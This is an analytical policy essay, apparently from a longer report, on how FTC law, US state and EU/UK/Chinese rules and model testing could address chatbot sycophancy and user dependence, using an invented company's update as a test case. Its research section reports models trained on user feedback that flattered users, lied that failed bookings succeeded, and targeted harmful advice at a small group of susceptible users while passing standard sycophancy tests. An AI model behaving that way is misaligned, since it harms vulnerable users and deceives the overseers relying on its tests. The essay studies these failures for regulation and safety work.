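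This theory does not easily cover dependence that no one designed, because the FTC distinguishes intentional steering from errors caused by technical limits. The hypothetical company deliberately chose its test scores but did not choose flattery. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from another law firm, ZwillGen, objects that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. A company can also avoid the charge by clearly disclosing its priorities, but disclosure would not help users who are already dependent.

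The proposal, which follows a December 2025 executive order by President Trump, also bears on state law. The FTC contends that federal law impliedly overrides state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where they conflict with it. EPIC replies in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that only Congress can override state AI laws, and that it had passed no law doing so by the end of July. EPIC's argument is the stronger one with respect to the policy statement, because such statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP (2026) notes. A court would have to find that a state law actually conflicts with the FTC Act itself, and it's hard to see a conflict in a law that requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI.

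Stretching section 5 would also meet political resistance. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. It also raises a free-speech objection, which a company could repeat if the FTC tried to dictate how friendly a chatbot may be. That objection would be weaker against an order to test new versions for dependence than against an order to change what the chatbot says.

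### Both tests applied to the warmer update

Suppose the invented company's advertisements promise "a friend who's always on your side". The FTC would struggle to prove that false, and a court might dismiss it as vague praise that no reasonable person relies on. If the advertisements said the company checks every update for its effect on users' well-being, the claim would be specific, material and false. But the company could settle the case by deleting that claim and continue to release whichever version scored highest.

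An unfairness case would address the update itself. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 people it brought back have tried to cut down and failed, and 500 of those 4,000 have developed depression or chronic insomnia that medical experts attribute to the warmer replies. The 500 illnesses would probably be a substantial injury, even among 10 million users. The failed attempts are evidence that the injury was hard to avoid, since the people who fell ill were among those who tried to cut down.

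The company would reply that the other 36,000 people enjoy the kinder chatbot. The FTC could accept this and still win if a routine check would have identified most of the people at risk without making the chatbot less warm for everyone else. If no such check existed, the court would have to weigh 500 illnesses against a modest improvement for 36,000 people, and section 5 contains no formula for doing so.

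Subscription fees would help the FTC's case less than they might help one under EU law. If 2,000 of the 4,000 users pay $20 a month, they spend $480,000 a year, but they agreed to the charge and can cancel in two clicks, without the on-screen obstacles that Amazon's customers faced. The FTC would have to persuade the court that users' attachment to the AI is itself an obstacle to cancelling.

If the case succeeded, the company would probably face an order to screen future updates but no fine for the original violation. It could face civil penalties if it then broke the order.

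## What youth online-safety laws require

Some of the newer statutes for minors no longer require an authority to prove the hardest parts of its case. One flattering reply to a 15-year-old may be enough to violate New York's statute, whether or not the child became dependent, fell ill or paid anything. Other statutes depend on what a company intended, what it could have foreseen or whether it checked for risks. When no one designed the dependence, what an authority must prove matters more than a statute's stated subject, because a law against "addictive" features can still fail to cover a chatbot that became hard to leave through training.

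### Lists of forbidden features

New York's law is the strictest. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including a general assistant like the invented company's. Customer-service bots and research or technical tools are exempt if they cannot discuss anything else.

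The law forbids operators to give minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features. Some are obvious inclusions, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging a child to keep secrets. Others describe how many chatbots ordinarily talk. The chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, present an output as its own opinion, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". The state's attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.

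A feature counts if it produces such an output "at any point" during an interaction, and the law does not mention intent or require harm. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a concern of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that a single unexpected output might make an operator liable. A company that trained its model against flattery and cut it to one reply in a thousand could still be liable for that reply.

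One item on the list does address optimisation, covering outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the chatbot's safety guardrails. The invented company might escape that item because it has no guardrail against dependence for its monthly test to supersede.

California's addictive-feeds law, SB 976 of 2024, also targets a specific feature. It restricts feeds in which posts are "recommended, selected, or prioritized for display" on the basis of a user's data, unless a parent consents. The state does not have to show that a particular feed is addictive, because the law defines an addictive feed by how it works. But the definition covers media that users generate or share, so a chatbot's private replies fall outside it.

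### Features meant to prolong use

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), New York's earlier law, California's and Hawaii's were already in effect, and the other nine would take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The laws differ much more in how they treat features that keep people talking.

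The bill that became California's SB 243 would have required companies to avoid "addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards", in StateScoop's words. PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues* described this as a ban on reward systems that encourage compulsive use. The enacted law, in force since January 2026, has no such ban. It requires operators to block sexual content for users they know to be minors and to remind those users every three hours to take a break. It also lets people sue for violations, as the ABA Journal notes, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation, but a user could not base a claim on a chatbot's warmth alone.

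Idaho's law kept a rule on rewards, but it only bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent of increasing engagement. The rule fits a game-like app whose designers chose to award badges at random. It does not address a model that learned to be warm, because friendly replies are hardly points and nobody at the hypothetical company chose them to increase engagement.

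Washington's law bars a wider set of "manipulative engagement techniques", including excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and displays of loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. Like "purposefully" in the EU's AI Act, the word "designed" is hard to apply when a test, not a person, selected the praise. The rule on guilt is easier to apply because it describes what the chatbot does at a recognisable moment.

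### Foreseeable harm and reasonable measures

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's law instead forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Under that wording, the company's purpose doesn't matter, and neither does how often the interaction happens. A provider with good intentions would still have to find out what its chatbot might do. But the law does not cover a foreseeable habit that is missing from its list of interactions.

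Most of the other states require "reasonable measures" against emotional manipulation and dependency, among other things, so liability depends on whether the company was careless. The invented company took no measures, so it would have little defence once a state had shown that the statute covered its replies. A company that screened every update and missed a rare problem would be much safer. California's newer chatbot law, SB 1119, also requires "reasonable measures" and adds risk assessments and independent audits. Brinsa contrasts this with New York, where a company has no comparable process to cite in its defence.

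Most of these statutes also consider what the provider knows, but about the user's age rather than the harm. The special duties towards minors usually apply when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by not asking users their age. But Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia does so where the risk of access to sexual material justifies it.

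New York closes the gap by giving every user the child's version until the operator has checked their age. The law's definition of a "covered minor" requires actual knowledge, but an operator may offer the listed features only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. The Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that this approach undermines the actual-knowledge standard. It does undermine that standard, and seems intended to.

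### The EU's proposed KIDS Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents the act as a way to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems and to replace diverging national rules. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before any of it becomes law.

Most of the publicity went to the social media rules. Children under 13 would generally be barred from holding accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 would need a parent to supervise a limited one. Article 14 treats chatbots differently. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

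The central duty is to avoid features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (quoted in Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). This wording helps the duty reach dependence that no one designed. "Behaviours" covers what a model has learned as well as what a designer specified, and "likely" means an authority need not wait for children to become dependent or prove that anyone wanted them to. The duty applies to general conversational chatbots as well as companions, so an authority need not decide whether a homework assistant that listens to a child's troubles has become a companion.

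Article 14 still leaves out some kinds of dependence, because it concerns simulated relationships and emotional dependency. A 16-year-old who can't choose a film, answer a message or start an essay without consulting a chatbot may be dependent on it without thinking of it as a person. Article 9 is broader. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) summarises it as covering designs "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use", but it applies only to social media and video-sharing platforms. Neither article covers a standalone assistant that people use compulsively because it is useful, rather than because they are emotionally attached to it.

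#### The limit on memory

Under the proposal, a chatbot could not, by default, reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it. According to the proposal's preamble, lasting memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of people.

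Memory can also protect children. A chatbot that forgets a child mentioned suicidal thoughts last night may miss what matters most today, which is why the proposal has a safety exception. New York's limit has no such exception and bars the use of personal or health information that is more than twelve hours old or comes from any previous session, without defining a session. The Future of Privacy Forum's example, relayed by Brinsa, is a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet that contains peanuts. The law may bar the chatbot from using the earlier mention of the allergy. The chatbot could give every child a general warning about nuts, but that is a poor substitute for remembering which child has the allergy.

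New York's rule is milder in another respect. It lets a chatbot remember which algebra problems a pupil got wrong, provided that information is not "personal to the user". The EU default would seem to erase that information too, although remembering algebra mistakes has little to do with emotional dependency.

#### Assessment, monitoring and training

Providers would have to assess risks before they release a system and keep monitoring it afterwards. Without monitoring, a company could assess a chatbot honestly and still miss dependence that develops months later. Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring duty. The exemption is understandable for a firm with a few hundred customers, but a companion app company with 30 employees can have a very large number of users.

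Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, even though training can make replies consistently empathic and agreeable. The article still covers the results of training, because the provider must avoid any behaviour likely to create emotional dependencies, whatever its source. But the invented company could still choose each version by thumbs-up clicks and 30-day return, and would have to rely on its risk assessment to catch any such behaviour that resulted. A rule about the optimisation signal, such as a ban on choosing versions by minors' return visits, would apply earlier in the process and be simpler to check, since an inspector could read the test criteria. But it would also stop companies from using a measure that sometimes shows only that the product is good.

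The proposal would place chatbots under the AI Act's supervisory system, so the authorities that enforce the Act's Article 5 bans would also enforce these duties. In a case about children, they could use either Article 5 or the proposal's Article 14. Article 5 applies only if significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, while likely dependency is enough for Article 14. An authority with limited evidence would presumably start with Article 14.

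### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 works mainly through risk assessment. Services that children are likely to use must consider how features that affect "how much children use the service" change the risk of harm. This requirement is relevant to dependence, but the Act's duties to children centre on harmful content, and it applies only to certain services. A chatbot is covered if users can share its output or their own characters with other users, or if it searches several websites. A private, one-to-one chatbot that does none of these things is generally not covered unless it produces pornography. Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025), in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes*, called this a regulatory grey zone.

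In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. A warm reply is not illegal content, so the change would not address dependence. The law firm CMS describes a further plan to keep minors away from chatbots whose primary purpose is sexual or romantic, and reports criticism that the plan misses general companion apps that can foster emotional dependency. It would also miss the invented company's assistant, whose primary purpose is to be useful.

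China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services protect adults as well as children. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have barred providers from making addiction, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. The invented company had no such goal, so it would not have broken that rule. But the draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction, and to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

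A duty to look for dependence applies regardless of intent. It would have required the company to find the 100,000 people who were not visible in its average. But it also requires a company to monitor every user's state of mind, in a country whose government can demand much of the information companies hold. A democracy that wanted the same protection for adults would have to decide how much of this monitoring could be done on users' own devices or with anonymous samples.

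### Vague thresholds and lonely children

Companies object that they can't tell what these laws prohibit. Roeingh asks when attachment becomes dependency and when ordinary politeness becomes the simulation of a relationship, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026), which supports the proposal, also calls for protections that are clearly defined and independently verified.

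New York's experience so far suggests that listing prohibited features does not solve the problem. An authority enforcing New York's rule does not have to prove intent or harm, but it is unclear which sentences the rule forbids. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum cited "I'm proud of you for telling me that," and the statute does not settle whether this is encouragement or flattery. The EU wording names the harm that matters but leaves companies to predict it. Guidance could narrow a phrase such as "likely to create emotional dependencies" as research accumulates, but research on dependence would not clarify a vague word in a list of forbidden outputs.

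Restrictions could also harm children who benefit from AI. Roeingh acknowledges that emotional engagement makes a companion useful to a lonely teenager. The Business Council of New York State says that students from poorer households who use AI in place of a private tutor would suffer most if companies withdrew it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 because its restrictions might have amounted to a ban on minors' use. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, responded to industry opposition by saying lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths. His argument strongly supports the items on suicide and self-harm, but it is a weaker justification for a ban on personal opinions.

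Supporters can fairly say that neither text bans chatbots or comfort. New York restricts emotional content that goes beyond "a direct response to a user prompt", so a child who says they feel lonely can still get an answer about loneliness, but the chatbot can't claim to have missed them. Some children would find that colder version useless and leave, perhaps for a foreign app with fewer safeguards. There is evidence that unhappy teenagers have a lot at stake. In a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, half of the regular users of AI companions reported negative emotions at least weekly, against 38% of all respondents. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, warns that unhappy teenagers may simply be more likely to seek out companions. If so, they would also lose the most from a rule that made companions worthless.

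### Parents and age checks

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that good parental controls suit different families better than bans or sweeping restrictions by age or content. It gives qualified support to the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress that would let parents customise their children's chatbot use. The EU proposal also relies on parents, since a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through parental tools.

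Parents often don't know what their children do with chatbots. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds reported using general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, compared with 26% according to parents. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide that use. Galissaire concludes that the main responsibility should stay with the companies. That seems right for dependence, because parents can check their own child's screen time, but only the company can see whether an update doubled the number of children who come back every night.

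A rule that applies only to minors needs a way to tell who is a minor, and this matters more the stricter the rule is. Adults in New York will have to prove their age to get a chatbot that offers an opinion. To limit the intrusion, the law requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and generally to delete the data immediately. These safeguards reduce privacy concerns but don't remove them, because some people will not trust any check. The EU proposal also applies its duties by default, until the provider has established that a user is over 18.

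### Free-speech challenges

The most serious threat to the American laws is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language of New York's law raises First Amendment concerns. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a companion-chatbot statute, but rulings on related laws give some idea of the arguments.

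California's addictive-feeds law has so far survived the main legal challenge to it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (September 2025), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to block the restriction on personalised feeds. NetChoice, a trade association, had argued that choosing what to show people is a form of expression. The court thought this depended on how each algorithm works, and that one that merely follows users' behaviour might not be expressive. It left room for individual companies to bring narrower challenges. But it blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide the number of "likes" from minors by default, because that rule restricted particular content.

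The invented company's monthly test resembles the feed in that case because it keeps whatever brings people back, and nobody there is trying to communicate a message by doing so. A state could therefore defend a rule about how companies select their models. New York's law is easier to challenge because it defines forbidden sentences by what they express. A ban on "personal opinions" is hard to present as anything but a rule about content, and courts usually require such rules to be closely tailored to a compelling reason.

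Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death declined to hold at that early stage that it was. Even if the company has no speech of its own at stake, users, including minors, have an interest in receiving information and ideas.

Courts have not always upheld duties to assess risk. In an August 2024 case also called *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions about content and then act as its censors. A duty to measure whether young users can cut down on using a product would be easier to defend if it were written in terms of use, because companies would not have to judge any idea harmful.

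Age checks have one important precedent in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. But the decision rested on the state's power to keep minors from sexual material they have no constitutional right to see. Minors have a right to most ordinary conversation, so the ruling offers less support for checking the age of everyone who wants a friendlier chatbot.

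### The warmer update under each law

Suppose 1,000 of the users who received the invented company's warmer update are 15-year-olds in New York, and the chatbot now greets them with "I missed you" and calls their ideas brilliant.

| Rule | What triggers liability | Decisive words or test | Does the update break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B (from January 2027) | A listed feature | "flattery or sycophancy" | Yes |
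| California, SB 976 | A listed feature | "recommended, selected, or prioritized for display" | No, because it covers feeds of user-shared media |
| Idaho (from 2027), rule on rewards | A design purpose | Rewards intended to increase engagement | No |
| Connecticut (from 2027) | Foreseeable capability | "reasonably foreseeable" | Only if the replies are among the listed interactions |
| California, SB 243 | Missing safeguards for a known minor | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | No |
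| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | A likely effect | "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Probably, if research links such replies to dependency |
| UK Online Safety Act | Failure to assess and reduce risk | "how much children use the service" | No, if the chatbot is private and does not search the web |

Once the law took effect, New York's attorney general could prove a violation with a transcript of one conversation in which the chatbot claimed a human emotion and flattered the user. The monthly test, the return rates and the managers' state of mind would not affect liability. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the statute does not specify how to count violations. If each of the 1,000 teenagers counted as one violation, the company could owe up to $25 million. If each forbidden reply counted, and each teenager had received ten, it could owe up to $250 million.

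Idaho's rule on rewards would not apply to the same company, because it gave out no points and its managers could truthfully testify that they never meant to hook a child. SB 243 would require even less. The company could keep the update if it knew the users' ages, reminded them every three hours to take a break and met the law's other duties. A teenager who opened the chatbot 30 times a night for five minutes at a time might never see a reminder.

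But a strict law can still fit the problem poorly. If the company responds to New York's rules by removing all warmth for minors but keeps its monthly test, the test will then favour whatever else brings teenagers back, perhaps quick, confident answers to every small decision. Few of the self-described dependents in the survey by Milton and colleagues used chatbots for companionship. If teenagers are similar, New York could eliminate the artificial friend and leave most dependence in place. Article 14 has much the same limit because it also addresses simulated relationships.

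### What adults lack

Most of these protections end at 18, although the evidence of harm includes adults. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms correlated with chatbots among both adults and minors, but limited scientific evidence on minors' engagement. Legislators can justify special rules for children, who have less experience and whom the law generally allows less freedom to take risks, but it is harder to justify giving adults almost no protection.

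The state laws give American adults disclosures and suicide protocols. Adults in the EU can rely on the AI Act and consumer law, subject to their burdens of proof. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) found the EU laws promising but of limited practical use against manipulative designs that cause dependency. The European consumer organisation BEUC produced the report with a legal clinic at Sciences Po after testing Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give adults an off switch but no equivalent of Article 14's duty to avoid likely dependency.

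In New York and under the EU proposal, adults could get the child's version of a chatbot by not proving their age. Someone who feared becoming too attached might do that deliberately, but someone already attached has a strong reason to complete the check, because passing it gives them access to the warmer chatbot.

Oddly, the age limit also ends the laws' protection at 18 even for users who already depend on the chatbot. A 17-year-old in New York might use the restricted version for a year and still come to consult it about everything. On their eighteenth birthday, the company may verify their age and switch on the flattery, the claims of affection and the memory of personal disclosures. No companion-chatbot law in the state would require it to check first whether the user could cope with them.

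## What tests of models and training records can show

Most of these laws require an authority to establish how the chatbot behaves. Under several, it also matters why it behaves that way and whether the company could have foreseen it. An authority can investigate all of this without studying users. It can test the chatbot's replies, and the company's training records may let it trace those replies to an optimisation signal.

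### Why raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

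To find out whether human ratings contributed, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data. In each pair, a person had picked the more helpful reply. A language model labelled the replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being picked. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be picked.

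As Anthropic trained Claude 2 on these preferences with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that its user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But two kinds of sycophancy declined when the researchers instead generated up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were at most part of the cause.

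### Training that singled out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what might happen if a company trained a model on feedback from its own users instead of from paid raters, who judge replies to other people's questions. The researchers started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

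In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies in some situation. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use in therapy-like conversations and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded, though nobody had instructed it to do either.

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made the therapy test more realistic by limiting the susceptible users to 2%. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while treating everyone else properly. It could respond differently to two users whose descriptions differed only in these traits. The result also held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

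The invented company's 100,000 lonely or anxious users are an even smaller share, 1%. The experiment shows that an average score can improve while a model treats a small group badly, without anyone choosing the group. It doesn't show how many real people would reward such treatment, because the researchers wrote the users' characters and decided what they would approve of. It also didn't test whether training can make a self-reliant person dependent, because the susceptible users were vulnerable from the start.

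The obvious safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. When they had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking test stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking customers out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of its users.

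The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. This reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so an authority may not be able to rely on it as evidence of intent.

### How much the ratings are to blame

Two studies from late 2026 weaken the case that ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on each model, giving nine comparisons. After learning from example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Training on preferences raised the score in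 only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training material may matter more than users' preferences. That hardly excuses a company, which chooses its own material. But it could weaken a case that blames only one training signal, such as users' thumbs-up clicks, because a chatbot that already flattered users might have kept doing so without the clicks. The study doesn't rule out an effect from those clicks, since it did not test a signal from users of a live product.

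Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, add that agreement is often the right response. The team, most of whom work at Meta, counted agreement as sycophancy only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In three large sets of human ratings, raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, often most strongly when the user was right.

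The source of the ratings made a large difference. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In a dataset that recruited raters from five countries to capture diverse values, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users choosing what they like, so their votes are probably the better guide to which replies users would give a thumbs-up.

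### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the clearest documented case of a behaviour reaching the public without anyone designing it. OpenAI's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company says it usually tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined a reward for thumbs-up clicks with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI blames their combined effect, though it thinks the reward for clicks probably amplified the sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

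Before launch, the automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company trusted the users' response over the experts' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI also said that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to how readily the model validated users. The difference could matter in court, because a company that overruled a specific warning knew more about the problem than one that ignored a vague feeling.

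OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when it had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday the company had seen a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found that, as well as flattering people, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company named emotional over-reliance among the resulting safety concerns.

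OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let volunteers try some versions early.

An authority could use these admissions to show that optimisation had produced behaviour contrary to the company's own rules. They are weaker evidence that the clicks caused it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and offered its explanation as an early assessment.

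### Tests for companion-like behaviour

Researchers outside OpenAI have published tests for some of the behaviours that its launch process missed. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. They collected one reply to each prompt from each of 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies, so a judge might rate its own developer's models more favourably. In the category they call user retention, 77% of replies contained the pattern, and the rate ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

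Those models are long out of date, and the prompts were designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the figures do not describe ordinary conversations. The category's name is also misleading, because it covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, and nobody measured whether such replies brought users back. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but nobody can tell from a reply whether anyone designed the model to give it.

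*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and sorted the replies by whether they reinforced companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. Reinforcing replies were much more common in all four models tested. The paper adds that users need emotional support as well as boundaries, so a reinforcing reply is not always a fault.

A single reply also reveals little about a relationship that develops over months. *CompanionBench* (2026) therefore tests models in Chinese and English through conversations that change with the model's replies. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom, because the test rewards substance over warmth, including knowing when to challenge a user. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the INTIMA measures with simulated users who disclose personal matters, and had three judges rate each reply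 for behaviours such as isolating the user or prolonging engagement.

None of this evidence measures dependence. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which introduces another companionship test, acknowledges that its scores do not address dependence in long-term use. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. These changes happen in a person over time, so a test that examines only the chatbot's replies can't detect them.

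#### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish test results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test of emotional reliance, in which a language model grades each reply on whether it complies with the company's policy on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time, and the October version passed 97.6%.

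The improvement is probably real, but the test overstates it. OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. The score also depends on how OpenAI defines unhealthy attachment, and a regulator might define it differently.

With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety review before release. OpenAI says the test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, and it separately estimates how common such problems are in real use. On a different set of artificial prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models scored 91% and 89% on emotional reliance, compared with 72% for the versions they replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement for users under 18 and states that the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming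 relationships" with users of any age.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from different developers and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to almost 48%. Placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate in every model. The increase averaged 7 percentage points, but was 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A regulator that tested a chatbot with a blank account could therefore miss how it responds after storing a year of information about a user. The finding also gives some support to the proposed KIDS Act's limit on memory, although the researchers measured agreement rather than attachment.

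### Comparing two versions

A benchmark can show that a chatbot flatters people, but not why. The strongest way to find out is to compare two versions that differ only in the training signal suspected of causing the flattery. The invented company would train two copies of its model on the same examples for the same length of time, but use thumbs-up clicks to train only one of them. Testers would put both versions through the same conversations, and graders would count the behaviours at issue without knowing which version they were reading. Because training involves some chance, the company would have to repeat both training runs. If the difference kept appearing, the clicks would be its cause.

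Each of OpenAI's changes in the GPT-4o update had looked harmless alone, so adding only the clicks to the old model might have revealed nothing. A better test would compare the complete update with the same update without the clicks.

The tests also need enough conversations with the people at risk. Suppose the version trained on clicks discourages lonely users from leaving in 60% of their conversations and everyone else in 5%, while the other version does so in 5% of all conversations. If 1% of users are lonely, the first version would do this about 56 times in 1,000 typical conversations and the second about 50 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 1,000 conversations with simulated lonely users, the totals would be about 600 and 50.

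Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. Many companies now train models by having a language model score their replies against written criteria. The researchers chose 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The instructions for writing the criteria did not mention sycophancy.

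In all 20 pairs, the copy trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% for the other copy. The gap grew steadily during training. If the criteria had made no difference, the chance of all 20 results going in this direction would be about one in a million. But the effect was small, and a third of the gap arose because the opposite criteria made models less sycophantic than neutral ones. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the copy trained to emphasise the value agreed inappropriately more often for some values and less often for others. Training a model towards a well-meant goal can therefore teach it to flatter, but doesn't always.

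Supportiveness had the largest gap, six points. Its criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views", which is close to the warmth in the invented company's update. In a 2026 experiment that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

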